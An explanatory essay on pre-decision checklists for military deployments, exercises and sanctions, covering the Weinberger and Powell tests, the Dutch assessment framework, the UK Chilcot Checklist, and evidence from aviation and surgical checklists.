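# Pre-decision checklists for military exercises, cyber operations, sanctions and military AI

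## What is a pre-decision checklist, and how could it change a decision?

A pre-decision checklist is a fixed set of questions that officials answer before they approve an action. Governments and armed forces use such lists, or advisers have urged them to, before they send forces abroad, hold military exercises, run cyber operations, impose sanctions or put artificial intelligence (AI) into military service. *Keep the Spark from the Tinderbox* (2022), an essay from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes that officers ask two questions before giving any order: how might the enemy perceive the action, and does that perception fit the strategy? *Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Army, lists 15 questions about whether a proposed action could widen a conflict. One concerns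 threats to a rival's political leadership, and another concerns any departure from a pattern of like-for-like responses. Each such question is a prompt, a single question or short instruction to consider something before deciding.

Checklists are common in aviation, nuclear power and medicine, as with the surgical safety checklist. Much of the work in these fields consists of known steps, and the danger is that someone will skip one. An official who approves a military exercise can complete every step and still misjudge how a foreign government will react, because no checklist can contain that answer. Whether a checklist can help with such a judgment depends a good deal on what kind of checklist it is.

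### What these decisions have in common

Officials often approve exercises, cyber operations, sanctions and AI deployments as routine business or as measures short of war. The result depends partly on how others interpret the action, or on how a system behaves in conditions that its tests did not cover. A finance ministry can draft sanctions that meet every legal requirement, and the target government may still take them for the start of a campaign to overthrow it. Software that recognised vehicles reliably in desert trials may misidentify them in snow.

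RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. A threshold therefore depends on what each side considers significant, and one side may not know about the other's. In 1995, during NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, alliance planners chose cruise missiles for an air-defence target purely for practical reasons, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation.

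This was inadvertent escalation, because a deliberate act intensified the conflict in a way that the side taking it did not intend. In accidental escalation, the act itself is unintended, as when a bomb malfunctions and hits the wrong place. A question about the rival's perceptions could have affected the choice of cruise missiles, but it would not prevent a bomb from malfunctioning.

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety look threatening to another, which responds in kind. Mazarr and colleagues give the example of moving aircraft away from exposed bases during a crisis, which a rival could see as preparation for war or as an effort to stabilize the situation. CNAS cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who noted in 1968 that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are.

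People disagree about how much harm such misreadings do. *Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, argues that provocative incidents can worsen a crisis but that truly inadvertent wars are rare. If that is right, a checklist aimed at misperception could do more to make crises milder than to prevent wars. Mazarr and colleagues acknowledge that a provocative step can also calm a confrontation if it deters the other side, and that their questions could wrongly suggest that any aggressive action brings war closer.

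Other errors come from the people who decide. Overconfidence is being more certain than one's accuracy justifies. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011), a chapter written for US intelligence agencies, reports that people tend to be overconfident where they know little and underconfident where they know a lot. Decision-makers will often know little about a rival's private intentions, so they may be overconfident in judging them. *The Good Operation* (2018), the UK Ministry of Defence handbook that contains the ten-part Chilcot Checklist, defines groupthink as conformity of thought within a group that makes its decisions irrational or dysfunctional. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information should have led a person to reject it. For example, a watch officer might see fishing nets on a boat and still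 treat it as hostile because the software labelled it so.

### Four tools that share a name

*Checking all the boxes* (Alfred, Barg-Walkow and colleagues, 2024), a review of checklist design for hospitals, defines a checklist broadly as "a list of action items or criteria arranged in a systematic manner". This definition covers equipment lists, flow charts for ambulance crews and criteria for grading trainees. In government, "checklist" refers to at least four tools: a memory aid for known steps, a list of open questions, a go/no-go gate, and a written assessment that someone must sign.

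A checklist used as a memory aid reminds experienced people of steps they know and intend to take but might omit under pressure. Alfred and colleagues call such an omission a lapse and distinguish it from a mistake, in which the person never arrives at the right solution. Lapses are typical of skilled people doing familiar work. In unfamiliar situations, people are more likely to misread the evidence or reason badly from it, and a reminder of the next step is then of limited use. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, cautions that diagnostic errors may call for training, supervision and decision support instead of a checklist. Judging a rival's intentions seems closer to diagnosis than to preparing an operating theatre.

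A list of open questions is meant for this kind of judgment. When an official already has a plan in mind, a question can draw attention to a possibility that conflicts with it. The official then looks for evidence or options they would otherwise have missed, and may change the decision. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave the psychological basis for this in *Considering the opposite*. They proposed that several biases come from people's failure to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They had participants consider the opposite in two experiments, one on new evidence about social issues and the other on impressions of personality.

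The advice has become popular, but Schwarz (2007) warns that it can backfire. Extra effort improves a judgment only when people already have a suitable strategy for the task; without one, "they will just do the wrong thing with more gusto". For example, staff who know nothing about the rival's navy could answer a question about its perceptions at length without getting any closer to the truth.

Medical trials collected in AHRQ's *Content-Specific Checklists* give some support to this reading. Heart specialists in training averaged 0.39 errors when interpreting electrocardiograms with a checklist and 1.04 without one. In another experiment, a checklist raised hospital residents' accuracy in heart examinations from 46 to 51 percent, but only if they could obtain more information while using it. A checklist of possible diagnoses made no significant difference among primary care physicians in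 ordinary practice. By analogy, a checklist question about foreign perceptions should help more when staff can consult someone who knows at least part of the answer.

Open questions on a checklist can also give a junior officer permission to object. Without them, a lieutenant with a doubt must interrupt the meeting and appear to challenge a superior. If the chair has to put the question to everyone, the lieutenant can raise the doubt by answering it. The UK Ministry of Defence goes further and makes it a duty to invite and offer challenge. Its handbook instructs senior staff to support juniors who raise objections and never to sideline them afterwards. That protection matters because a lieutenant who expects to be punished for objecting is unlikely to do so, even when asked.

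A go/no-go gate is a checklist item whose answer can stop the action. It gives a named person a veto and changes the default, so that the action waits until that person confirms that a condition holds. The gate therefore depends on that person being willing to say no. Engineers have a stronger version, the forcing function, which makes the unwanted act physically impossible. Alfred and colleagues rank checklists below forcing functions and above policies, training or vigilance alone.

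The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows the difference between raising a question and setting a gate, a condition that must be met before acting. American ships dropped practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface. President Kennedy had worried that the Soviets would mistake the charges for an attack, but his concern did not become a condition that the ships had to meet before dropping them. According to CNAS, the submarine's commanders did mistake the charges for an attack and seriously considered using nuclear torpedoes.

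A written assessment creates a record with a name on it. The US Department of Defense's *Deliberate Risk Assessment Worksheet* has space for remarks by the person who prepares or approves it, and for later feedback on how well the risk controls worked. Planners of the next operation or an inquiry can use this record. It may also affect the decision itself, since people who expect to defend a decision may think harder about it.

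The evidence on that last point is mixed, and much depends on timing and audience. The psychologist Philip Tetlock told Beck (2017) in an interview that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. He said accountability helps only when people know before deciding that they will have to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they do not know, and when they feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. Tetlock and Kim (1987) tested the effect of timing in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*. Participants studied people's answers to a personality test and predicted their behaviour. Those who knew beforehand that they would have to justify their responses made more accurate predictions, with more appropriate confidence, than those who learned this only after seeing the answers and those who never had to justify anything.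 A checklist meets almost none of Tetlock's conditions if it reaches staff after they have settled on a plan and is signed by a commander whose wishes everyone knows.

### An invented case

Suppose a naval staff must approve a yearly five-day exercise with an ally, held 60 miles from a rival's coast. This year the planners have added a submarine-hunting drill because suitable ships happen to be available. The rival keeps its nuclear missile submarines at a nearby base. Nobody on the staff opposes the plan.

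A duty officer using a memory aid goes through the usual items, finds that no one has warned merchant ships, and sends the warning. This makes the exercise safer for passing ships but does not change the drill itself.

To answer an open-ended question about how the rival might read this year's changes, the staff consults a lieutenant who follows the rival's navy. She points out that hunting submarines near that base could look like practice for destroying the rival's nuclear deterrent. The staff then considers holding the drill 200 miles further south, though it may still change nothing.

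Under a gate, no submarine-hunting drill may take place within 150 miles of the base until the foreign ministry confirms that it has notified the rival. The ministry has not confirmed this, so the drill cannot start on Monday, whatever the staff thinks of the lieutenant's argument. The rule would also delay a drill that the government wanted the rival to notice.

For the written assessment, the commander must state how likely the rival is to send warships in response, give reasons, and sign. She writes 10 percent. If the rival then sent warships, that alone would not prove her wrong, but after 30 such exercises a reviewer could compare the estimates with what happened. She might seek a second opinion if she learned of the requirement at the start of planning, but if the form arrived the night before, she would more likely write down reasons for the plan she already had.

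A staff could use all four checklists, but this would take time and attention. Alfred and colleagues warn that too many checklists, even well-designed ones, produce "checklist fatigue" and reduce efficiency.

### Process, decision and outcome effects

A checklist has a process effect if people discuss or record different things, a decision effect if they choose differently, and an outcome effect if events turn out better. In the naval case, the lieutenant's remark in the minutes is a process effect and moving the drill is a decision effect. The checklist has an outcome effect only if the rival then reacts more calmly than it otherwise would have. Evidence for one effect is not evidence for the next, because a different discussion may not change the decision, and a different decision may not improve the outcome.

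A checklist doesn't change a decision when staff write down their answers and carry on as before. Tetlock and Mellers discuss this problem in terms of process accountability, which means judging people by how they reached a conclusion rather than by whether it proved right. Critics fear that procedures can become rituals, and that staff spend their effort on persuading superiors of their rigour instead of on understanding the outside world.

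A different decision need not be a better one. For example, a staff might review 100 proposed exercises, of which 10 would provoke a dangerous response. It cancels 5 of those 10 and 9 of the 90 harmless ones. After someone adds an alarming prompt, it cancels 8 of the dangerous exercises and 30 of the harmless ones. In the standard statistical model of such judgments, the staff is no better than before at telling the two groups apart, only more willing to cancel. Tetlock and Mellers make this argument about analysts who must spot countries developing nuclear weapons. They argue that unless accountability changes what information people use or how they process it, it can only change the mix of errors. Whether the new mix is preferable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If the prompt had instead led the staff to consult an expert, it might have cancelled the same 8 dangerous exercises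 and still only 9 harmless ones, which would mean it had become better at telling them apart.

Luck also makes outcomes hard to interpret. Tetlock and Mellers borrow an equation from economics, y = a + e, in which y is the result an employer values, a is the employee's effort, and e is noise the employee cannot control. When e is large, one result is weak evidence of a. Careless staff may still hold an exercise without incident, and even careful staff may face a rival who was looking for a pretext, so an effect on outcomes shows up only over many comparable cases.

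Two studies have looked for a link between process and outcome in foreign policy. *Decision Making during International Crises* (Herek, Janis and Huth, 1987) examined US presidential decisions in 19 crises after the Second World War. The researchers checked each decision for seven symptoms of defective decision-making, and outside experts rated the outcomes. Crises with many symptoms tended to end worse for US interests and were more likely to increase international conflict. Later evidence on the Cuban missile crisis, the best documented of the 19, suggested that the study had relied on incomplete sources, which casts doubt on its ratings of process. *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (Schafer and Crichlow, 2002) examined 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993, with outcomes rated by 21 experts. The structure of the deciding group and its handling of information were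 both significantly related to outcomes. Stress and lack of time mattered very little, which counts against the explanation that easy situations produce both good procedure and good outcomes.

These findings make it plausible that better procedure leads to better outcomes, but they are correlations, and researchers who score a past decision often know how it ended. Neither team tested a checklist, so even if orderly deliberation improves results, the findings don't show whether giving officials a list of questions makes them deliberate that way.

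## Which question lists do governments use before sending forces, and have they worked?

The best-known lists for decisions to send troops abroad come from the United States, the Netherlands and Britain. An American defence secretary announced six tests in a speech in 1984. The Dutch government works through a list of points in a letter to parliament, and British officials have had a list of ten headings since the inquiry into the Iraq war. All three have affected how people argue about military operations, but there is much less evidence that any of them changed a decision.

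### United States: Weinberger's tests and Powell's questions

The American tests came out of a failed mission in Lebanon. In *Why We Should Fight*, a history and defence of the tests, Schake (2026) recounts how President Reagan's advisers split in 1982 over joining a multinational force there. Secretary of State George Shultz favoured joining, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and the heads of the armed forces feared an ill-defined mission that would escalate, as Vietnam had. Reagan sent the troops. In October 1983 truck bombers killed 241 American service members at their barracks in Beirut, and Reagan withdrew the troops four months later.

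Weinberger (1984), in *The Uses of Military Power*, set six conditions for committing American forces to combat abroad:

1. The engagement is vital to the national interest of the United States or its allies.
2. The government commits troops wholeheartedly and intends to win, or it does not commit them at all.
3. It has clearly defined political and military objectives, and knows how its forces can achieve them.
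4. It keeps reassessing whether the forces fit the objectives.
5. It has reasonable assurance of support from the public and Congress.
6. It is using force as a last resort.

Weinberger said he had deliberately phrased the tests negatively as a note of caution. Most of them read like pass/fail conditions for sending troops, but he gave nobody the power to stop a deployment, and a president could declare a test passed. The requirement to keep reassessing applies mainly after troops have been sent.

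General Colin Powell had commented on a draft of the speech as Weinberger's military assistant, and in 1989 he became chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. In *U.S. Forces*, Powell (1992) nevertheless called fixed rules for going to war dangerous, because an enemy could learn too much from them about American intentions. He also compared them to deciding in advance to take the elevator in any fire, whatever the state of the shaft. He preferred to ask questions about each case. Is the political objective important, clearly defined and understood? Have all nonviolent means failed? Will force achieve the objective, and at what cost? Has someone analysed the gains and risks? How might the situation develop once force has changed it?

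Powell's version is therefore a list of open questions. Later writers mostly ignored his warning and merged the two lists into a set of conditions called the "Powell Doctrine". Schake credits Powell with adding two of these conditions, a clear exit strategy and international support.

The Gulf War of 1991 is the best case for a question list having influenced a decision, though it probably affected how the United States fought rather than whether it did. Record (2007), in *Back to the Weinberger-Powell Doctrine?*, writes that Powell had serious reservations about driving Iraq out of Kuwait by force and would have preferred to protect Saudi Arabia and give sanctions time to work. President George H. W. Bush chose war anyway. Powell then assembled an attacking force three times the size of the one that invaded Iraq in 2003, for the much smaller aim of freeing Kuwait, and Bush stopped once the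 coalition had achieved that aim.

The size of the force and the limited aim both fit Weinberger's tests. But Powell was a Vietnam veteran who had vowed not to take part in another half-hearted war, so he might have given the same advice even if Weinberger had never made the speech. In his 1992 essay, Powell presented the decision not to march on Baghdad as an example of how his questions were applied. Because he wrote it after the war, the essay is better evidence of how he defended the decision than of how Bush reached it.

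In the Balkans, the questions affected the decision-making process at most. Record finds no evidence that President Clinton or his foreign-policy team found the doctrine very useful, and they used force in Somalia, Haiti, Bosnia and Serbia when vital interests were not clearly at stake and public support was not assured. Powell argued against intervening in Bosnia. Schake recounts that at a 1993 meeting Madeleine Albright, the ambassador to the United Nations, asked him what the point was of having a superb military if the government could not use it.

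In War on the Rocks' *A Second Look at the Powell Doctrine*, the defence scholar Frank Hoffman thinks the debate over the doctrine did some good during crises in the Balkans and Africa. Record thinks the doctrine's caution had a harmful side effect, leading either to inaction or to operations that put the safety of the troops above the mission. Commentators also disagreed about what NATO's 1999 bombing of Serbia over Kosovo had shown about the doctrine. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *About the "Powell Doctrine"* quoted one journalist who called the doctrine the Pentagon's biggest casualty of the war. Another thought it had been right in the Gulf but wrong in Kosovo, where a gradual increase in bombing had worked.

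By 2003 Powell was secretary of state, and he raised some of his own questions with President George W. Bush, telling him that Iraq would shatter like a crystal glass and that the United States would own the pieces. He also telephoned the invasion's commander, General Tommy Franks, to question the number of troops and the length of the supply lines. The administration still invaded with a comparatively small force. Record concludes that the administration violated key parts of the doctrine because Iraq arguably threatened no vital American interest, the force was too small to keep order afterwards, and Bush announced no increase to stabilise Baghdad until after he had replaced his defence secretary in late 2006.

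The questions seem to have affected the process but not the decision, because a senior official raised the right doubts and the plan went ahead. Schake is more critical of Powell. She says he played a consequential role in planning and carrying out wars in Afghanistan and Iraq that did not meet his criteria. On outcomes, Record warns that even several hundred thousand troops might not have made Iraq stable enough to rebuild.

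The latest American test is the war with Iran. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth invoked Reagan's defence policy in a December 2025 speech and, according to The Washington Times (2025), presented the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites that June as an application of Weinberger's doctrine. The Post Millennial, a conservative news site, reported that he listed four conditions, which did not include support from the public or Congress. Schake judges that the strikes had a clear objective, decisive force and an exit strategy, but that Congress had not authorised them, the administration had not tried to build public support, and diplomacy was still going on.

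In February 2026, less than three months after that speech, the United States went to war with Iran again. Schake concludes that this decision passed none of the tests. President Trump announced many aims, ruled out ground troops, did not consult Congress and attacked during negotiations. According to news reports she cites, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had raised one of the doctrine's central questions before the decision by warning Trump that the resources did not match the objectives.

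Chris Gibson, an army veteran and former congressman, applied the criteria in a 2026 essay for the Hoover Institution and reached a similar verdict. Unlike Schake, he thinks the government had strategic objectives but confused everyone because its leaders kept naming different ones. Both wrote after months of inconclusive fighting, when it was easier to see which tests the plan had failed. Richard Fontaine took a different view in *Trump's Way of War* (2026), which Foreign Affairs published days after the war began. He described Trump's approach as the reverse of Powell's, with flexibility in place of decisive force. Schake quotes his conclusion that Trump's approach had in some ways worked better in recent history than a dogmatic use of Powell's doctrine.

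Critics have faulted the questions as well as the presidents who ignored them. Hoffman recalls that Shultz disliked the idea of "checklists" in diplomacy. Record complains that Weinberger never said how to tell a vital interest from a lesser one. The White House has declared vital interests at stake in every major American combat intervention since 1945, so in practice this test excludes very little.

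Clear objectives can also change once the fighting starts. The United States spent the last two years of the Korean War resisting the forced return of Chinese prisoners, an aim nobody could have written down at the outset. Public support can be strong at the start and disappear later, as it did in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. Record argues that against an enemy like Nazi Germany, early force would have been better than force as a last resort. He considers the demand for massive, quick and decisive force perhaps the most important weakness. He thinks such force is rarely possible except against the weakest opponents, because others avoid open battle and try to outlast American political will.

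Hoffman shared many of these objections in the 1990s. He thought few situations would ever meet all the criteria, and he disliked serving officers setting conditions for elected leaders. After some 5,300 American deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan, he came to see value in having the questions, though he still called their formulation flawed. He changed his mind because he thought unasked questions and rosy assumptions had contributed to those deaths. That is a good argument for asking the questions, but it doesn't show that leaders determined to act will listen to the answers.

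### Netherlands: a letter to parliament

The Dutch have tied their list, the *Toetsingskader* (assessment framework), to a legal duty. The government adopted the framework in 1995, while Dutch soldiers were serving as UN peacekeepers in Bosnia, and revised it in 2001, a year after a parliamentary committee chaired by Bert Bakker reviewed how the country had decided on earlier missions. Since 2000, Article 100 of the constitution has required the government to inform parliament before it deploys forces to maintain or promote the international legal order, unless compelling reasons prevent this.

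The government usually begins by sending parliament a short notice that it is looking into a contribution. Once the cabinet has decided, it sends a full letter covering the points in the framework: why the Netherlands should take part, the legal mandate, which other countries are going, whether the mission is militarily feasible, the risks, which units are suitable, how long they will stay and the cost. Members of parliament then question ministers and debate the plan. Article 100 gives them no formal veto, but cabinets look for broad support. Ministers weigh the points in the framework together rather than treating each as a pass-or-fail condition.

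The checklist clearly affects the process, since the reasons and risks appear in a public document before the troops leave. Its effect on decisions is harder to judge, partly because the full letter comes after the cabinet has decided, so ministers may write it mainly to justify their choice. But they know from the start that they will have to write it, and research on accountability by Philip Tetlock and his colleagues suggests that knowing in advance that they must explain a decision can make people think more carefully.

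In one case the plan changed after the letter. In January 2011 Mark Rutte's minority government proposed a police-training mission to Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, and needed opposition votes for a majority. To win them, it promised to lengthen the training and to get an assurance from the Afghan government that police trained by the mission would not take part in offensive military operations. The letter gave the opposition a detailed plan to bargain over. But a government with a safe majority might have conceded nothing, so the shortage of votes may explain the changes better than the framework does.

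### Britain: the Chilcot Checklist

British decision-making had a poor record before anyone wrote the British list. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Decision-making in Defence Policy* (2015) examined the 2006 deployment to Helmand, a province in southern Afghanistan. Planners expected the mission to involve reconstruction and improving government, and sent just over 3,000 troops. The Taliban soon besieged small British outposts in the north of the province, and Helmand eventually required 32,000 British and American soldiers and as many Afghan troops. When the committee tried to find out who had made the decision, nobody admitted making it, and one former defence secretary said he had not known he was in the chain of command.

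The committee blamed weak challenge and confused responsibility, but also ignorance of Afghanistan. British officials had spent almost no time in rural Afghan communities and did not speak Pashto. As late as 2010, nobody in the Afghan section of the Foreign Office in London had served in Afghanistan. A question about sources of evidence might have revealed this lack of knowledge but could not have supplied what was missing. The committee welcomed two reforms the government had already made, a National Security Council of senior ministers and clearer lines of responsibility in the defence ministry, but still doubted that decision-makers were better informed than they had been over Helmand.

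Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry found in July 2016 that the UK government had failed to achieve its stated objectives in Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary, officials did not properly understand the situation they were entering, planned poorly for the period after the fighting, and paid too little attention to the resources they would need. The ministry also conceded that it had struggled to work with other departments, mainly for cultural reasons. Officials across government then drew up the ten-part Chilcot Checklist as a rule of thumb, and in January 2018 the ministry built its handbook, *The Good Operation*, around it.

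The ministry says the handbook is not a set of steps "to be followed slavishly". It tells officials to start by assuming that a problem has no military solution, so that anyone who wants to use force has to argue for it. They should always include doing nothing among the options, map the paths an operation could take, assign probabilities to them, and record key decisions and the reasons for them. The handbook also lists warning signs, such as a deadline set by politics or military planning rather than events, or a plan that seems to assume the best case.

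A guide to reasonable challenge at the back of the handbook tells senior staff to give reasons when they reject an objection, and not to expect the objector to have a solution ready. It tells objectors to speak up early, bring evidence and keep it short. It suggests a private conversation or a small meeting instead of a large one where people are taking positions, and asks objectors to accept the final decision unless someone has broken the rules on propriety. This is sensible advice for keeping a working relationship, but it could also keep a serious doubt out of the minutes, where ministers or a later inquiry might see it.

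Ministers can order an operation regardless of the answers under the ten headings, even if an official reports that it has no clear definition of success. Roberts wrote in *Virtuous Decision-Making in War* that the handbook "merely scratches the surface" of Britain's poor performance in joint political and military decisions.

In 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer was assembling a coalition that might send troops to Ukraine to support a ceasefire. Ed Arnold, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, applied the checklist to this possible deployment in RUSI's *Back to the Future*. He judged that two headings were met, two were developing and six were not close to being met.

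| Heading | Main question | Arnold's verdict on a force for Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | Why do we care? | Met: Ukraine's future matters to British security |
| Analysis | What is happening now? | Met: the picture is much clearer than in 2003 |
| Scenarios | What might happen next? | Developing: Washington and Moscow are setting the terms |
| Options | What should we do? | Developing: the force could become an open-ended commitment |
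| Legal implications | How do we ensure action is lawful? | Not met: a UN mandate would be hard to get |
| Policy and strategy | What does success look like? | Not met: no prime minister has defined a Ukrainian victory |
| Resource | What do we need to deliver? | Not met: the force would tie up about half the field army |
| Planning and doing | How should we do it? | Not met: the joint headquarters is too small, and France might pull out |
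| Policy performance | How will you monitor performance? | Not met: there is no defined mission to measure |
| Evaluation | Is the policy working? | Not met: there is no defined mission to measure |

Under the resource heading, a good answer counts the soldiers needed to sustain a deployment as well as those deployed at any one time. Keeping a British brigade of 5,000 in Ukraine would take 15,000 soldiers, a fifth of the whole army, because a second brigade would be recovering and a third training. Arnold argues that this would endanger Britain's promise to act as NATO's strategic reserve.

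Arnold wants Starmer to satisfy the whole list before taking the decision to parliament. That would turn ten open questions into ten requirements, a much stricter use than the ministry describes. Almost any operation would fail the last two headings at the start of planning, because nobody can say how to measure a mission that does not yet exist. Arnold also notes that planning itself has a drawback, since the more Starmer prepares a British-led force, the more likely Trump is to treat it as an available option.

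Arnold's essay is an outsider's assessment, so it does not show how ministers used the checklist, if they did. He says that military officers and defence officials know it well but that it needs to reach other departments, which is evidence that it has affected procedure inside one ministry. He names no operation that it stopped or changed. He says that the interventions in Helmand in 2006 and Libya in 2011 would have failed the checklist, but he concedes that this is clearest with hindsight, and both came before the checklist existed.

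### Why the effect on decisions is hard to show

In all three countries, the people involved, votes and political pressures could have produced the same decision without the list. In the United States, people who favour the list also tend to favour restraint. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Weinberger Doctrine*, Weinberger told senators in January 1981 that the country should not go to war unless vital interests were at stake, almost four years before the speech in which he announced his tests. Record describes that speech as expressing a growing consensus among military leaders after Vietnam. Powell opposed both wars against Iraq and both interventions in the former Yugoslavia, and Gibson says he himself strongly opposed the war with Iran. When a cautious official cites the questions and advises against a war, caution may explain both the use of the questions and the advice.

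The same problem affects comparisons of outcomes. The John Quincy Adams Society's *Why America Should Return to the Powell Doctrine*, written to promote the doctrine, argues that the United States avoided quagmires when its leaders considered the criteria, whether or not they knew of the doctrine. If they did not know of it, the list cannot have caused their success. The pattern may show that careful leaders do better, or that they choose easier wars. Record observes that the 1989 invasion of Panama passed all of Weinberger's tests, but the opponent was also very weak. Controlled experiments can separate the effect of a checklist from the traits of people who choose to use one, but researchers cannot randomly assign wars to governments.

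Hindsight can also affect the scoring, as in the studies of past crises, because "clear objectives" and "last resort" are matters of judgment. Such judgments can differ widely even on a recent operation. Hegseth offered the strikes of June 2025 as a model of Weinberger's doctrine, but Schake found that they fell short of many of its standards.

Cancelled operations create the opposite bias, because they leave few traces. If British ministers had decided in 2002 to drop the plan to invade Iraq because nobody could tell them what would happen after the fighting, there would have been no Iraq Inquiry, and the papers might have stayed secret for decades. A list could therefore have prevented several bad deployments and still be known mainly for the wars it failed to prevent. To detect such an effect, a historian would need dated drafts showing what officials planned before and after they answered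 a question.

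## What did checklists change in surgery and aviation?

Surgeons and airline crews, unlike governments that send troops abroad, do similar work thousands of times a day. Each case ends within hours or weeks, so researchers can count missed steps, complications and deaths. Studies of surgical checklists range from one in which deaths fell by nearly half in eight hospitals to one that found no clear change across a Canadian province. In cockpits, observers have watched experienced pilots go through a checklist aloud without checking anything.

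### Aviation: how experienced crews misuse a list

The cockpit checklist dates from the crash of Boeing's Model 299, the prototype of the B-17 bomber, on take-off at Wright Field, Ohio, on 30 October 1935. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Checklist* describes the crew as very experienced. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Model 299 Crash* (1935), a board of officers ruled out structural and engine failure and blamed locked elevator and rudder controls, which made the aircraft impossible to fly. The Army Air Corps introduced checklists because of the accident, according to *Where did checklists come from?* (Schultz, 2012). A written list suits this kind of error well because everyone agrees that the controls must be unlocked and a pilot can see whether they are.

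Airlines relied on checklists for half a century with almost no research on how crews used them. In the late 1980s, American investigators named misuse of a checklist as a probable cause of three major accidents within 25 months. In two of them, the crew tried to take off without extending the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that give extra lift at low speed. The psychologist Earl Wiener told one of the inquiries that he knew of no research on how to design a checklist, and a search of American and Western European databases found none.

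For *Cockpit Checklists* (1993), Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews on 72 flights at one major American airline, without telling the crews what the study was about. They also interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines and searched three databases of accidents and incidents.

At most airlines, the pilots set up the aircraft from memory, and then one read each checklist item aloud while the other checked it and answered. The list backed up the pilots' memory and each pilot watched the other, but crews lost both safeguards in ordinary ways. At night, some took out the card but did not turn on a light to read it. Others touched the card but left it in its slot and recited the items from memory. Some readers never looked up at the controls, and their partners often gave the correct answer as soon as they heard the item, especially during a busy approach. Some pilots called out several items at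 once and got the answers back in a batch.

A crew can give the correct response to a checklist item even when the control is set wrong. In the cockpit recording from Delta Flight 1141, one of the two flights without flaps, the crew gave the proper responses for the flaps, but less than a second passed between challenge and response, which left little time to look. Many of the pilots whom Degani and Wiener interviewed said they had at some point looked at a control in the wrong position, seen it as correctly set and given the normal response.

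Schedules caused other failures. A crew in Denver reached the fuel item on the checklist before the fuel had arrived and skipped it, meaning to come back. About ten minutes after take-off, they noticed that nobody had fuelled the plane. The person who reported the incident said that on roughly 75 percent of the airline's departures from Denver, the crew finished the checklist before the fuel was on board, so crews had evidently grown used to leaving the item open.

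Degani and Wiener's work is good evidence of how people misuse checklists, but it cannot show how many crashes checklists prevent. They did not intend to produce statistical estimates, and they had no comparison group of flights without checklists. Accident databases also contain the cases in which a checklist failed, but few in which it caught an error.

Boeing responded partly with technology, building an electronic checklist into the 777. Its main aim was to prevent the errors crews make with paper checklists (Boorman 2001). But automation can fail too. Both of the flights that took off without flaps had an automatic warning for that mistake, and neither warning worked.

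### Surgery: large gains in eight hospitals, little change in Ontario

The World Health Organization (WHO) checklist has 19 items, which a surgical team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Most are facts to confirm, such as the patient's identity, where to operate, whether antibiotics were given in the past hour and whether all sponges are accounted for. A few are prompts for discussion, in which team members introduce themselves by name and the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each raise any concerns about the case.

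*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested the checklist at eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. It compared 3,733 patients treated before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 treated after. The complication rate fell from 11.0 to 7.0 percent and the death rate from 1.5 to 0.8 percent. The share of patients who received all six tracked safety measures rose from 34 to 57 percent, and correct use of antibiotics rose from 56 to 83 percent.

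Both the process and the outcomes improved, but not always at the same hospitals. One hospital gave 94 percent of its patients all six measures both before and after it adopted the checklist, yet its complication rate fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent. That drop may have come from the team briefings, which the researchers could not measure, or from something other than the checklist.

The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison hospitals, so any other improvement during those months would look like an effect of the list. A local researcher led the project at each site, and staff may have worked more carefully because they knew they were being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found the same improvement whether or not an observer was in the operating room, which is somewhat reassuring, but teams without an observer could still have known about the study.

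Ontario provided a much larger test when it required hospitals, from July 2010, to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared outcomes in the three months before and after each of 101 hospitals adopted its checklist, covering more than 200,000 procedures. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent. Neither change was statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced it.

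The Ontario checklists may still have prevented some deaths. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from a 20 percent fall in the odds of death to a 3 percent rise. That range includes a modest benefit but not the near-halving seen in the eight hospitals. About 60 percent of the Ontario procedures were outpatient operations, against about 10 percent in the eight-hospital study, so there was less harm to prevent. Yet Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths among inpatients or emergency patients either. Like the eight-hospital study, the Ontario study had no comparison group. It also relied on hospitals' own reports of how often they used the list, and on administrative records that can miss complications.

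*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a Norwegian trial in which five surgical specialties at two hospitals adopted the list in random order, so that those still working without it provided a comparison group. Complications fell from 19.9 percent without the list to 11.5 percent when teams completed all of it. The reduction shrinks from 8.4 to 7.5 percentage points when the analysis includes 820 procedures in which teams should have used the list but skipped some or all of it. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 percent, which could be due to chance.

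Haugen and colleagues randomised only five units, and the two groups ended up with different patients. Orthopaedic operations made up 33 percent of the procedures without the checklist and 55 percent of those with it. The effect on complications remained after they adjusted for this and other differences, so their trial is probably the best evidence that a checklist can reduce harm in a well-equipped hospital.

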